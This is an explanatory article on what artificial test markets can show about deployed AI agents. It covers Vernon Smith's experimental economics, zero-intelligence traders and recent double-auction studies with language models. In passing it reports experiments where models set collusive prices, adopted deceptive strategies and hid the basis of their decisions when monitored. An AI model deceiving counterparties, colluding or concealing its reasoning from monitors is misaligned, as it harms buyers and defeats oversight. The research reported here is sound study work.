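# What simplified sandbox economies can and cannot reveal about deployed AI agents

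## Sandbox economies and the question of transfer

A sandbox economy is an artificial market or business in which AI agents buy, sell, set prices or negotiate under rules and payoffs that a designer has chosen. The agents are language models connected to tools, so they can place bids or reorder stock as well as write text. Researchers build these economies to measure how agents behave without putting real customers or money at risk. Some are simple auctions that last a few rounds, while others imitate a whole firm. In Vending-Bench, for example, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

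Language models that set prices in simulated markets can behave collusively, keeping prices high where competing sellers would undercut one another. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) reviews this work and notes that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt can change the behavior. A shop owner about to let such a model set prices would want to know whether it will collude with a nearby competitor, but the owner's prompt, customers and rivals will differ from those in the experiment. A sandbox result transfers if it also holds in its field counterpart, the real market or deployment it is meant to tell us about.

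Economists have debated for decades whether results from experimental markets with human traders transfer to real economies. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2002), which explains that year's economics prize to Daniel Kahneman and Vernon Smith, most economists long regarded their field as a non-experimental science that had to rely on observing real economies. Smith found in 1962 that small groups trading under simple auction rules came close to the price that theory predicts, and he later worked out what an experimenter must control for such a result to be meaningful.

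### Sealed and leaky sandboxes

The phrase "sandbox economy" also has a wider use. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. The paper sorts these markets by origin (intentional or spontaneous) and by permeability, the extent to which the sandbox and the outside economy can affect each other. A spontaneous and fully permeable sandbox is just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to something close to this. Their main worry about permeability is contagion. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs set off a sudden market collapse, and warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy.

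In its narrower sense, "sandbox economy" covers only the artificial markets that researchers build for testing, which are intentional and nearly impermeable. Sealing these markets protects outsiders from the agents, but it also excludes the customers, rivals and consequences that the agents will meet later, so their behavior may not transfer to deployment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors may come to require tests in an impermeable sandbox before agents are deployed. Such a rule would protect people only if agents' behavior in the sandbox helped predict their behavior outside it.

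### Environment, institution and behavior

Smith (2007), in *Economics in the Laboratory*, divides a market experiment into an environment, an institution and the behavior that results. The environment consists of the endowments, preferences and costs that give people a reason to trade. The institution consists of the rules that determine which messages traders may send (bids, offers, acceptances), who sees them, and when a message becomes a binding contract. The experimenter sets the environment and the institution, and observes the behavior.

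Smith (1987), in *Experimental Methods in Economics (ii)*, writes this as mⁱ = βⁱ(Eⁱ | I), where mⁱ is the message trader i sends, Eⁱ is the trader's characteristics (preferences, knowledge, initial holdings), and I is the institution. The function βⁱ is the trader's behavior. Traders can't choose outcomes directly. At an auction, for example, they can only bid, and the rules turn everyone's bids into a winner and a price.

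Sealed-bid auctions show how much the rules affect bidding. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If N bidders have values drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 and each maximizes expected surplus, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value in equilibrium, or three quarters with four bidders. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects only whether they win, and they do best to bid their full value. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, had six people bid under both rules over eleven periods. Four of them bid their full values in the second-price auction, either immediately or after a few trials, and second-price bids were significantly higher overall (p < 0.001). Someone who saw only the first-price bids might have attributed them to the bidders' caution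 rather than to the auction's rules.

When the trader is an AI agent, the designer writes its preferences into the prompt as reward text, such as an instruction to maximize profit and a list of costs. The rest of the agent's side of the environment is a starting balance and some stock. If software simulates the customers, they are part of the environment too. Smith warned in 1987 that nobody should apply results from programmed buyers to a real market without first showing that the results hold with human buyers.

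The tools make up much of the institution. An agent that can post prices but has no tool for writing to its rivals cannot strike an explicit bargain with them, even if it otherwise might. Its behavior therefore depends on both the model and its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model. In Smith's division, the harness's reward text is part of the environment, its tools are part of the institution, and its memory and control loop are part of the trader. A company that puts a tested model in a different harness may change all of these at once, so a finding that "this model colludes" leaves out most of what the company needs to know.

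### Induced value

Outside the laboratory nobody can observe what a good is really worth to a buyer. Smith's way round this was to assign the value himself. In induced value theory, which he set out in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976), the experimenter has people trade a worthless token and promises to redeem it for cash. Suppose a buyer will receive $3.00 for her first token, $2.25 for a second and $1.50 for a third:

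| Tokens bought | Total cash from experimenter | Profit if each token costs $2.00 | Profit if each token costs $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 1 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $5.25 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $6.75 | $0.75 | −$0.75 |

At a price of $2.00, the buyer does best by buying two tokens, and at $2.50 by buying one. The experimenter therefore knows her demand at every price and can add up all the buyers' demand to find the market demand.

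In general, let R(q) be the cash a buyer receives for q tokens, p the price she pays per token, and U her utility for money. She maximizes U[R(q) − pq], and at the maximum R′(q) = p, so she buys until the next token brings in just what it costs. This condition does not depend on U, so the experimenter needs to know only that she prefers more money to less. Smith replied in 1980 to the complaint that this is artificial, saying that shares, bonds and banknotes also get their value from the claims they give their holders.

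### Conditions for control

The derivation holds only if the buyer prefers more money to less, a condition Smith had already stated in 1976 and called nonsatiation. The 1980 paper added a precept, "complexity", that people also care about the effort of trading, the fun of winning and what others earn. Smith's *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) gave the list of precepts that experimenters still learn, and Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), give short examples of it. Saliency means that rewards depend on what people do, in a way they understand, so a fee for showing up is not salient. Dominance means that the reward outweighs the other drawbacks and pleasures of taking part, which is why experimenters often add a commission of a few cents for each trade. Privacy means that people know only their own payoffs, so they can't act on envy or generosity based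 on what others earn.

Smith had evidence that privacy matters, although it sounds like the least important of these. In one group of experiments, every buyer valued a unit at $4.20 and every seller had a cost of $3.10, with more units for sale than buyers could take. Competition should then push the price down to about $3.10 and give buyers the entire gain. Prices moved toward $3.10 faster or more clearly when people knew only their own figures. In two sessions, Smith revealed everybody's figures partway through, and prices jumped before competition among sellers gradually brought them back down.

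### What replaces cash for a language model

A language model has no use for cash, and most designers tell it to maximize profit. In 1980, Smith considered experiments in which people earn make-believe profits. He thought such profits do no harm as long as people get more satisfaction from a larger score, and that asking people to act as if the profits were real can be informative. But he expected the results to depend more on the experimenter, the group of subjects and the difficulty of the task than they would with real payments.

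In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. Each model did each task 20 times under every prompt, and some prompts offered pay for correct answers. The offers had no detectable effect on accuracy. Lack of room for improvement can't fully explain this, since the models averaged only 27% on counting zeros and 25% on sudoku under the neutral prompt. The result suggests that offering money in a prompt does not make models try harder. It does not show that models ignore payoffs when they choose between a high price and a low one, because every task had a single right answer and the models had no obvious reason to hold back. When reward text does affect behavior, it probably does so by specifying the agent's goal.

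A prompt that states an agent's aims can strongly affect its behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models reject low offers, much as people do, unless the experimenter explicitly tells them to act as purely rational maximizers. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) cites a related experiment in which results were closer to human ones when the prompt stated the payment and omitted the instruction to maximize profit. A designer can thus add or remove a preference with one sentence, which is more control than Smith had over his students. But the result may then depend on that sentence, and the deployed agent may be given a different one.

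Smaller changes in wording have less consistent effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which the experimenters reworded the description of the payoffs without changing the rules or payoffs. Presenting every outcome as a gain had small effects that varied from model to model.

Dominance is harder to secure than saliency because developers train models to follow values that can compete with the payoff in the prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier online shopping experiment in which the values a model learned in training could override what the user wanted. If an agent in a sandbox passes up a profit, the designer cannot tell from the financial records whether it missed the opportunity or declined it. An economist testing a theory of profit-maximizing firms would want to suppress the trained values, but someone trying to predict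 a deployed agent's behavior should leave them in, because the agent will still have them when it is deployed.

### Parallelism and validity

All of this concerns control inside the laboratory. To generalize from laboratory results, Smith relied on a premise he called parallelism, which states that what experiments establish about people and markets also holds outside the laboratory under similar conditions. He took the word from astronomy, where scientists assume that the physics tested on Earth also governs the stars. He did not think economists could accept the premise without evidence, and called for field tests of any behavior that laboratory experiments had reliably reproduced.

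Smith had two replies to critics who found experiments unrealistic. If the theory under test also omits the missing feature, the complaint is really about the theory. And if the critic has no field data showing a difference, the complaint is speculation. These replies defend a theory test well, but they give much weaker support to a company that cites a sandbox result as a reason to deploy an agent. The company is making a claim about the real shop, so it ought to supply the field evidence itself. The question of transfer is unsettled even for human subjects. Steven Levitt and John List later argued that features of the laboratory, such as being watched, change how people behave. Healy asks his students who has the burden of proof. His own view is that experiments provide provocative examples worth considering in the field, with no guarantee that the results will carry over.

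Healy equates parallelism with what other social scientists call external validity, which is whether a result holds for people, agents, settings or stakes other than those tested. Construct validity is an earlier question, whether a score measures what it is said to measure. The effort tasks in *Artificial Effort* show how it can fail. If a participant in an online study pastes each puzzle into a chatbot, the score measures access to a good model rather than human effort. Bargaining scores raise a similar doubt. *When Guardrails Look Effective* points to supply-chain experiments in which prompt settings and the choice of model provider could dominate how two agents divided the gains. A large share in such a test may be weak evidence of negotiating skill.

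### Four claims that might transfer

Whether a sandbox result transfers to deployment depends on how strong a claim it is used to support. The weakest claim is that a behavior can occur. In experiments, language models have adopted deceptive strategies when the incentives favored it, and have even concealed the basis of their decisions when monitored. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) accepts this as evidence of capability, but notes that most of the games lacked the feedback and enforcement of real marketplaces. One clear instance is enough to show that a behavior can occur, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it can't, since deployed agents will meet situations the sandbox's designer never thought to include.

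A stronger claim is that some change shifts behavior in a particular direction. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* describes an experiment in which models chose how much costly effort to exert under different contracts, and more deliberation moved their choices closer to what game theory predicts. For this result to transfer, more deliberation would have to move a deployed agent's choices in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount.

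Buyers of AI systems often care most about how agents rank against each other. *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulated trading competition, produced a "winner-take-most" outcome in which a few models captured most of the gains. The competition used a single market configuration, with 20 agents, 8 types of item and 6 time steps. A model that leads when goods are scarce might fall behind when they are plentiful, and *Market-Bench* proposes varying supply and demand to test this.

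The strongest claim gives a number, such as the rate of a behavior or the size of an effect. If the rates carry over exactly, so do the ranking and the direction, but the ranking and direction can carry over even when the rates do not. Suppose agent A lies in 40% of sandbox negotiations and agent B in 20%, but the rates in the field are 4% and 2%. The ranking is the same, but both sandbox rates are ten times too high.

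A sandbox's numerical claims need to be checked against field data for the same quantity. The sandbox in *MAS4BE* (2026) simulates business customers to help a sales team decide whom to contact. In a live trial, the version that used signals from the simulation did 0.54 percentage points better than an otherwise similar version without them (p = 0.024), so the simulation was useful. That trial did not test the sandbox's "what-if" projections, which still have no outside check. In one cycle, the sandbox projected that a group of customers was becoming readier to buy, a planner moved about fifteen daily contacts to that group, and its first-purchase rate rose from 0.09% to 0.14%. This was a single uncontrolled episode, and the paper does not count it as evidence of an effect.

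## Smith's double auction with human traders and with random bidders

The first classroom markets seemed to refute the theory of supply and demand. The economist Edward Chamberlin, who published his results in 1948, gave each of his Harvard students a card that made them a buyer or a seller of one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer's card showed what the unit was worth to them, and a seller's card showed what it would cost them to supply it. The students walked around the room and haggled in pairs until nobody could find another deal, and Chamberlin wrote each agreed price on the blackboard.

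### A market small enough to work by hand

Suppose three buyers value one unit at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides this gain between them. At any price between 5 and 8, the buyers at 10 and 8 want to buy and the sellers at 2 and 5 want to sell, so this range is the competitive equilibrium. Their trades create a total gain of (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = 11, the most that any set of trades can yield.

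People who haggle in pairs can easily miss this outcome. If the buyer at 10 meets the seller at 9, they can agree on 9.50 and both profit, for a combined gain of 1. If the buyer at 8 then trades with the seller at 2, their combined gain is 6. The buyer at 4 cannot cover the last seller's cost of 5, so trading stops with a total gain of 7 and an allocative efficiency of 7/11, or 64%.

Three trades are also possible: 10 with 9, 8 with 5, and 4 with 2. Each is profitable, but the total gain is only 6, or 55% of the maximum. Economists call the buyer at 4 and the seller at 9 extra-marginal, because neither would trade at an equilibrium price. When they trade, they take the place of someone who would have gained more.

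Chamberlin's students traded too much in this way. Bergstrom (2002) reports in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* that 39 of Chamberlin's 46 sessions had more trades than the theory predicted, and none had fewer. Average prices were usually lower than predicted. Berczi (1979) notes in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* that Chamberlin could explain the extra trades but not the low prices. Chamberlin concluded that economists, who can see where the supply and demand curves cross, had unconsciously assumed that buyers and sellers could see it too.

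### Public offers and repeated rounds

Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's exercise as a Harvard graduate student. In a recollection that Bergstrom quotes, Smith lay awake one night in 1955 and decided that the experiment was a good idea but used the wrong kind of market. He reasoned that someone who wants to show that equilibrium is out of reach should choose a market institution that favors it, so that a failure would be convincing.

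Smith therefore replaced private haggling with the double auction that stock exchanges used, in which everyone hears every bid and ask and anyone may accept one. He also ran each market for several rounds and kept each trader's value or cost the same throughout, so that traders could learn from earlier prices.

In the first of the ten tests that Smith (1962) reports in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, 11 buyers and 11 sellers held cards ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. Nobody knew anyone else's number, and no cash changed hands. The theory predicted six trades at $2.00:

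| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Dispersion around $2.00 | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Number of trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Dispersion here is the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, as a percentage of that price. Prices moved strongly toward the prediction in eight of the ten tests, including some with lopsided supply and demand. In one lopsided test, every seller had a cost of $4.00 or less, but buyers outnumbered sellers and the predicted equilibrium price was $10.75. The average price rose from $5.29 in the first round to $7.17, $9.06 and finally $10.90.

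Smith also tried to work out what moves the price. He considered the total profit that traders would make if every one of them could trade at the current price. In the small market above, this total is 11 at any price between 5 and 8, but 12 at a price of 9 and 14 at a price of 3. Away from equilibrium, traders are counting on profits that they cannot all obtain, and Smith found that prices moved faster the larger this excess was. This rule fitted his data better than the usual explanation, excess demand, which is the number of units buyers want beyond those on offer. Smith and Inoua (2023) later described the equilibrium price as a generalized median of the traders' values and costs. In the small market, these are 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, and their middle is the range from 5 to 8.

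Two of the ten tests did not fit the theory well. In one, all the sellers had the same cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, and prices settled about $0.20 above it. Profits in this test were imaginary, and a seller who accepted $3.10 would have made none. The high price was due to the lack of real payments. When Smith repeated the test with real payments and a commission of five cents a trade, every trade in the third round took place at exactly $3.10.

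In the other test, only sellers could call out prices, roughly as in a shop. Some buyers overpaid in the first round and then refused high offers, and the average price ended at $2.12, below the predicted $2.25. Bergstrom reports that Smith returned to this question in 1964 and found that prices tend to favor the side that stays silent. The effect was modest, and these one-sided markets were as efficient as double auctions.

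### Traders that bid at random

Smith wrote in 1962 that he could imagine a market approaching equilibrium only if its traders learned from experience. About thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder obtained nearly the same efficiency from traders that learned nothing. Sunder describes how this work began in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022). He was skeptical of the widespread view that program trading caused the 1987 stock-market crash, and he designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded in a double auction by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. The market had six buyers and six sellers, and its equilibrium price was between $82 and $86.

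The students wanted to compete against a program written by their teacher. Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller running it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, with every price in the range equally likely. The program, which they named a zero-intelligence trader, had no memory and did not try to maximize anything. When twelve copies traded with one another, prices varied more than the students' prices but still came close to equilibrium. Efficiency was around 99%, almost the same as in the student market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none that changed the result.

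The small market helps to explain the result. Let each buyer bid at random between 0 and its value, and each seller ask at random between its cost and 12. Pick a buyer and a seller at random, have both quote a price, and let them trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The chance that a given pair will trade on any one attempt is:

| | Seller at 2 | Seller at 5 | Seller at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
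| Buyer at 10 | 32.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |
| Buyer at 8 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Buyer at 4 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The wasteful trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 9 is possible but rare, because the buyer must bid near the top of their range and the seller must ask near the bottom of theirs. Pairs with more to gain are more likely to trade. If the attempts continue until no profitable pair is left, the expected total gain is about 10.3 out of 11, an efficiency of 94%, even though this simplified market has no public offers.

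Without the no-loss rule, all six traders draw their prices from the whole range between 0 and 12, regardless of their values and costs. Given enough attempts, everybody trades, so the total gain is the sum of the values minus the sum of the costs, 22 − 16 = 6, no matter who trades with whom. Efficiency drops to 55%. In the five markets Gode and Sunder reported in 1993, random bidders averaged about 78% efficiency without the rule and 99% with it, compared with 98% for human traders.

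The auction's rules limit how much random bidding can waste. Suppose a seller with a cost of zero has one unit for sale. One buyer values it at 1, and very many others value it at a lower amount, β. All bid at random without risking a loss, and the highest bid wins. With so many low-value buyers, their highest bid will be almost exactly β, so the high-value buyer loses if they bid below β, which happens with probability β. The market then wastes 1 − β. The expected waste is β(1 − β), which is never more than a quarter, so expected efficiency is at least 75%. The waste is limited because lowering β makes the high-value buyer's loss more wasteful but less likely. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81% in a double auction where all traders quote before the best bid and ask meet. If trading stops after one round of quotes, expected efficiency can be as low as 50%.

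### Objections to the random-trader result

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute both halves of Gode and Sunder's conclusion. They first argue that the random traders' prices do not converge in any useful sense. The median standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53 for random traders, against 1.70 for people in later rounds. Random traders' prices tend to narrow during a round because the traders with the most to gain usually trade early and leave. But prices are just as widely spread at the start of the next round, whereas dispersion among Smith's students generally fell from round to round. A program that used past bids and asks to estimate which offers others would accept, and then chose the most profitable one, had a median of 1.74, almost the same as people's. Some learning therefore seems necessary for stable prices, although it need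 not be sophisticated.

Gjerstad and Shachat's second objection is that Gode and Sunder credited the market with something the traders supplied. The 1993 paper called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. An exchange can check that buyers have the money they bid, but it cannot stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, because it has no record of that value. On this view, refusing to trade at a loss is a simple form of rationality in the trader. Sunder considers the rule so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from a market's ordinary rules on settling trades. Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the rule belongs to the traders, since removing it changes the trading program and leaves the auction alone. Still, the traders need surprisingly little else for an efficient outcome.

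Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can differ considerably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability calculations predict the size of the gap. In Smith's market where every seller had a cost of $3.10, random sellers who never trade at a loss would always ask for $3.10 or more. Their average price would be above equilibrium, and more rounds would not bring it down. Smith's paid students reached $3.10 exactly. Gode and Sunder's prices came close to equilibrium partly because of the supply and demand curves they had chosen.

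### Scoring the market and scoring the traders

A good market outcome may therefore reveal little about the traders' skill. If language models reached 99% efficiency in a double auction like Gode and Sunder's, they would only match bidders that pick numbers at random. The score would show that the models mostly avoided trading at a loss, which is useful to know about an agent that might misread its own costs, but it would be no evidence that the agent can plan or bargain.

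Random bidders are therefore a useful baseline. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the method, which is to fill a market with traders that have no strategy, see what the market mechanism produces, and attribute any remaining difference from real markets to how real traders behave. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) applies it to price ceilings. In theory, a ceiling above the equilibrium price should change nothing, yet it affects prices in laboratory markets. Random traders have no idea of a normal price for the ceiling to influence, yet they reproduce many of these discrepancies, though not all. A ceiling rules out the highest asks, so the remaining random asks are lower on average.

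The random-bidder baseline also explains some features of real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model of random order placement on London Stock Exchange data. Given each stock's order arrival rates, the model explained 96% of the variation across 11 stocks in the gap between the best bid and the best ask. Realistic gaps in a simulated exchange are therefore weak evidence that its traders resemble real ones.

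Other scores from the same auctions do separate good traders from bad ones. Efficiency measures only the total gain, so a trader can take most of the profit from a trade with a weaker opponent without changing the score. *Why Robots Failed* describes experiments by De Luca and Cliff in which people and trading programs competed in a double auction. Three adaptive programs consistently did better than the people. A test of bargaining skill should therefore compare individual profits, and it should vary the opponents in case a trader does well only against a particular rival.

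In more complicated markets, the traders' skill can affect the total as well. Sunder reports that efficiency falls when random traders trade in several linked markets and hold stock between them. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that people do clearly better than random traders in such markets. A baseline measured in one market does not apply to another, so a tester has to run the random bidders again whenever the rules or the supply and demand change.

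### How far the human result extends

Smith's result with human traders has been unusually easy to reproduce. Lin and colleagues (2020) pooled about 2,000 classroom experiments on trading and bargaining and found that double-auction prices and quantities were close to the theory's predictions and varied little between classes. Ikica and colleagues (2023) ran 104 double-auction markets with more than 1,700 people, and prices converged within a few rounds. Early prices tended to be below equilibrium because buyers at first bargained more aggressively than sellers. Prices in Smith's first test also began too low, and aggressive bargaining by buyers may account for some of the low prices that puzzled Chamberlin, whose students played only one round.

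These replications mostly share the conditions that Smith chose. He pointed out in 1962 that he had held supply and demand constant for several rounds, though they seldom stay constant in real markets. When he raised demand partway through the test with his best-performing group, a graduate class in economic theory, the average price rose to $3.68, above the new equilibrium of $3.45, then fell to $3.52 in the next round.

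Smith's traders also could not resell what they bought. He removed this restriction in experiments with Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, published in 1988. Their traders exchanged shares that paid a random dividend at the end of each round and were worthless after the last. In a typical design with 15 rounds and an average dividend of 24 cents, a share was worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start, and 24 cents less after each round. The traders knew the odds and could calculate this value. Even so, in 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose far above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Bubbles were less likely, but still occurred, when the traders had experience of earlier sessions. In later experiments, bubbles were especially strong when traders had plenty of cash or easy credit.

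The trading rules were still those of a double auction, so the difference came from the good being traded. In the 1962 markets, a buyer could not sensibly pay more than the number on their card. Someone buying a share may pay more than its dividends are worth, hoping to resell it for even more, so the price depends on what traders expect of one another. Smith's 1962 result is good evidence about markets where people buy things to use, but it gives little guidance on how the same people will trade things they can resell.

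## The same laboratory markets with language models as traders

Smith's double auction worked for people, and almost as well for programs that bid at random. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reran Smith's first market with language models in place of students. None of the three models tested fully reached the competitive equilibrium, even though language models can read the price history and avoid losing trades.

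### Smith's first market again

As in 1962, 11 buyers and 11 sellers have values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and theory predicts six trades at $2.00. The largest possible gain comes from pairing the buyer at $3.25 with the seller at $0.75, the buyer at $3.00 with the seller at $1.00, and so on. The six pairs gain $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and nothing, for a total of $7.50. Because the last pair gains nothing, five trades are enough for 100% efficiency.

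Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked a trader at random from those who had not yet traded in that round. It showed the trader the best bid, the best ask and the history of offers, and gave it the chance to make an offer. A new offer had to beat the best one on its own side. If it also met the best offer on the other side, the two traders traded at the price of the earlier offer and left the round.

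Struski and colleagues ran ten such markets with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 traders in a market were copies of the same model. The figures below for each model are averages over its ten markets. Smith's figures come from his single 1962 session, for which there is no efficiency figure.

| Traders | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
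|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Trades | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | Dispersion | 27.6% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| | Efficiency | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trades | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| | Dispersion | 24.7% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| | Efficiency | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Trades | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
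| | Dispersion | 20.1% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| | Efficiency | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Smith's students | Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| | Dispersion | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved steadily closer to $2.00, as the human students' prices did, and in the last round its prices were still about three times as dispersed as theirs. The Gemini traders completed fewer trades in every later round than in the first.

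The two OpenAI models lost efficiency in different ways. The six equilibrium trades gain $1.25 each on average, and the trades that GPT-5.4 completed gained between about $1.16 and $1.44. Those trades were good, but the market lost so much because most of the others never happened. GPT-5.4 mini made about as many trades as theory predicts but still missed 9% of the gains in its best round, so some of its trades must have involved the wrong traders, such as a seller whose cost was above $2.00.

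### One cent at a time

In all three markets, most offers beat the previous best by one cent. Such an offer puts a trader first in line and gives up almost no profit. But if the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes about 100 offers, and the round may end before then.

Any trader can end this early by accepting the other side's offer, and the models differed in when they did so. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap was almost zero. Gemini accepted gaps of about $0.50 on average. In the GPT-5.4 mini market, buyers accepted gaps of about $0.25, while sellers mostly waited. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent, but nearly 40% of the buyers' were more than 25 cents. These impatient buyers are probably a large part of why the smallest model came nearest to equilibrium. They may also explain why its average price started at $2.33 and was still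 $2.13 in the last round, since buyers who concede first tend to pay more.

Gemini doesn't fit this explanation well. Its traders accepted wider gaps than GPT-5.4 mini's but completed fewer trades. Accepting a wide gap often means trading far from $2.00, which would account for Gemini's high dispersion, but nothing in the results explains why it completed fewer trades. Struski and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking by size, because they did not design the experiment to test it.

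Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning text of only one model, Gemini. Words such as "secure" and "guarantee" were more common when it closed a gap, and words such as "improve" and "maximize" were more common when it moved by a cent. This fits the idea that Gemini's traders put profit first and considered the risk of missing a trade only later. But the text may not reflect what caused the decisions, and the researchers treat it only as suggestive.

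The first offer in a market also had a surprisingly strong effect on the other side. In the GPT-5.4 markets, once one side had opened, nearly every trader on the other side opened at exactly its own value or cost, which left no profit in the offer. A seller responding to a buyer's offer, for example, could have asked for more and lowered the price later. So the same model often began by offering to give up all its profit, then later refused to give up a few cents to complete a trade. No one would predict that combination from an instruction to maximize profit.

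One-cent steps also matter for research on collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) counts one-cent price cuts as a possible sign of tacit cooperation between sellers, but Struski and colleagues found that such cuts were the models' ordinary way of trading.

### How much the design contributed

The 300-turn limit is the most obvious possible source of an artifact, and random turn-taking makes it tighter by wasting turns. Suppose the best bid is $1.90 and the best ask is $2.10. The five buyers with values of $1.75 or less and the five sellers with costs of $2.25 or more can't improve on these prices without risking a loss, which the prompt forbids. On average, these ten traders receive 10 of every 22 turns at the start of a round, 10 of every 16 after three trades among the others, and 10 of every 12 after five. This leaves few useful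 turns for the last profitable trades.

Struski and colleagues accept that a higher turn limit might produce more trades, but argue that slow convergence still matters because a market wastes gains from trade until it reaches equilibrium. This is a fair point about a market where traders have limited time. But a turn in the simulation has no fixed length, so three hundred turns might correspond to a few seconds or a whole day. Traders on a real exchange also do not wait for software to call on them.

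But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because traders who bid at random would probably have coped with it. A random buyer with a value of $3.25, bidding anywhere between zero and that value, would meet an ask of $2.10 on about 35% of its turns. Gode and Sunder's random bidders reached about 99% efficiency in their own markets. A random-bidder baseline would have shown how much of the loss in Struski and colleagues' markets was due to the limit and how much to the models, but they don't report one.

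The prompt may have encouraged the small steps. It instructed each buyer to buy at the lowest possible price and to make a bid "strictly higher than the current standing bid", which draws attention to the smallest allowed increase. It mentioned that a round could end at "a cap on orders" but gave no number, and the simulation actually counted turns, including those on which nobody made an offer. A trader could have worked out the limit from the turn numbers in the history, but only after the first round. Adding one sentence to explain that traders earn nothing if they fail to trade might change the results considerably, but nobody has yet reported trying it.

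Struski and colleagues also ran every model at its default settings, so some models may have done more reasoning than others before each offer. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.4 trades badly in general or only at its default settings.

Better human data would be unlikely to close the gap between people and models, because many later replications with people also converged within a few rounds. Still, the human benchmark is a single session from 1962, which could have been lucky, and it is compared with an average of ten markets, which hides the variation that a single session shows. The direction of the gap in the last round is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio of three to one.

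Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had already run the same 22-trader market with ChatGPT-4.0 under looser rules. Traders posted prices when asked, the software matched any bid and ask that met, and a round ended only after three final calls produced no new prices. Traders completed six trades in four of the five rounds and five in the other. Average prices by round were $2.04, $2.20, $2.11, $2.12 and $2.02, with reported dispersion of 4.2%, 20.0%, 11.3%, 11.8% and 2.7%.

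Jia and Yuan concluded that models cannot reach equilibrium because they do not learn from earlier rounds, but their results support only a weaker claim. Trade counts matched the theory almost exactly, and the last round's average price was only two cents off. They saw no steady improvement, but a single series of five rounds is too short to rule one out. They do not define their measure of dispersion, and the figures fit an average absolute deviation, which tends to be smaller than the standard deviation Smith used. So the final 2.7% does not show that the models beat his students' 3.5%.

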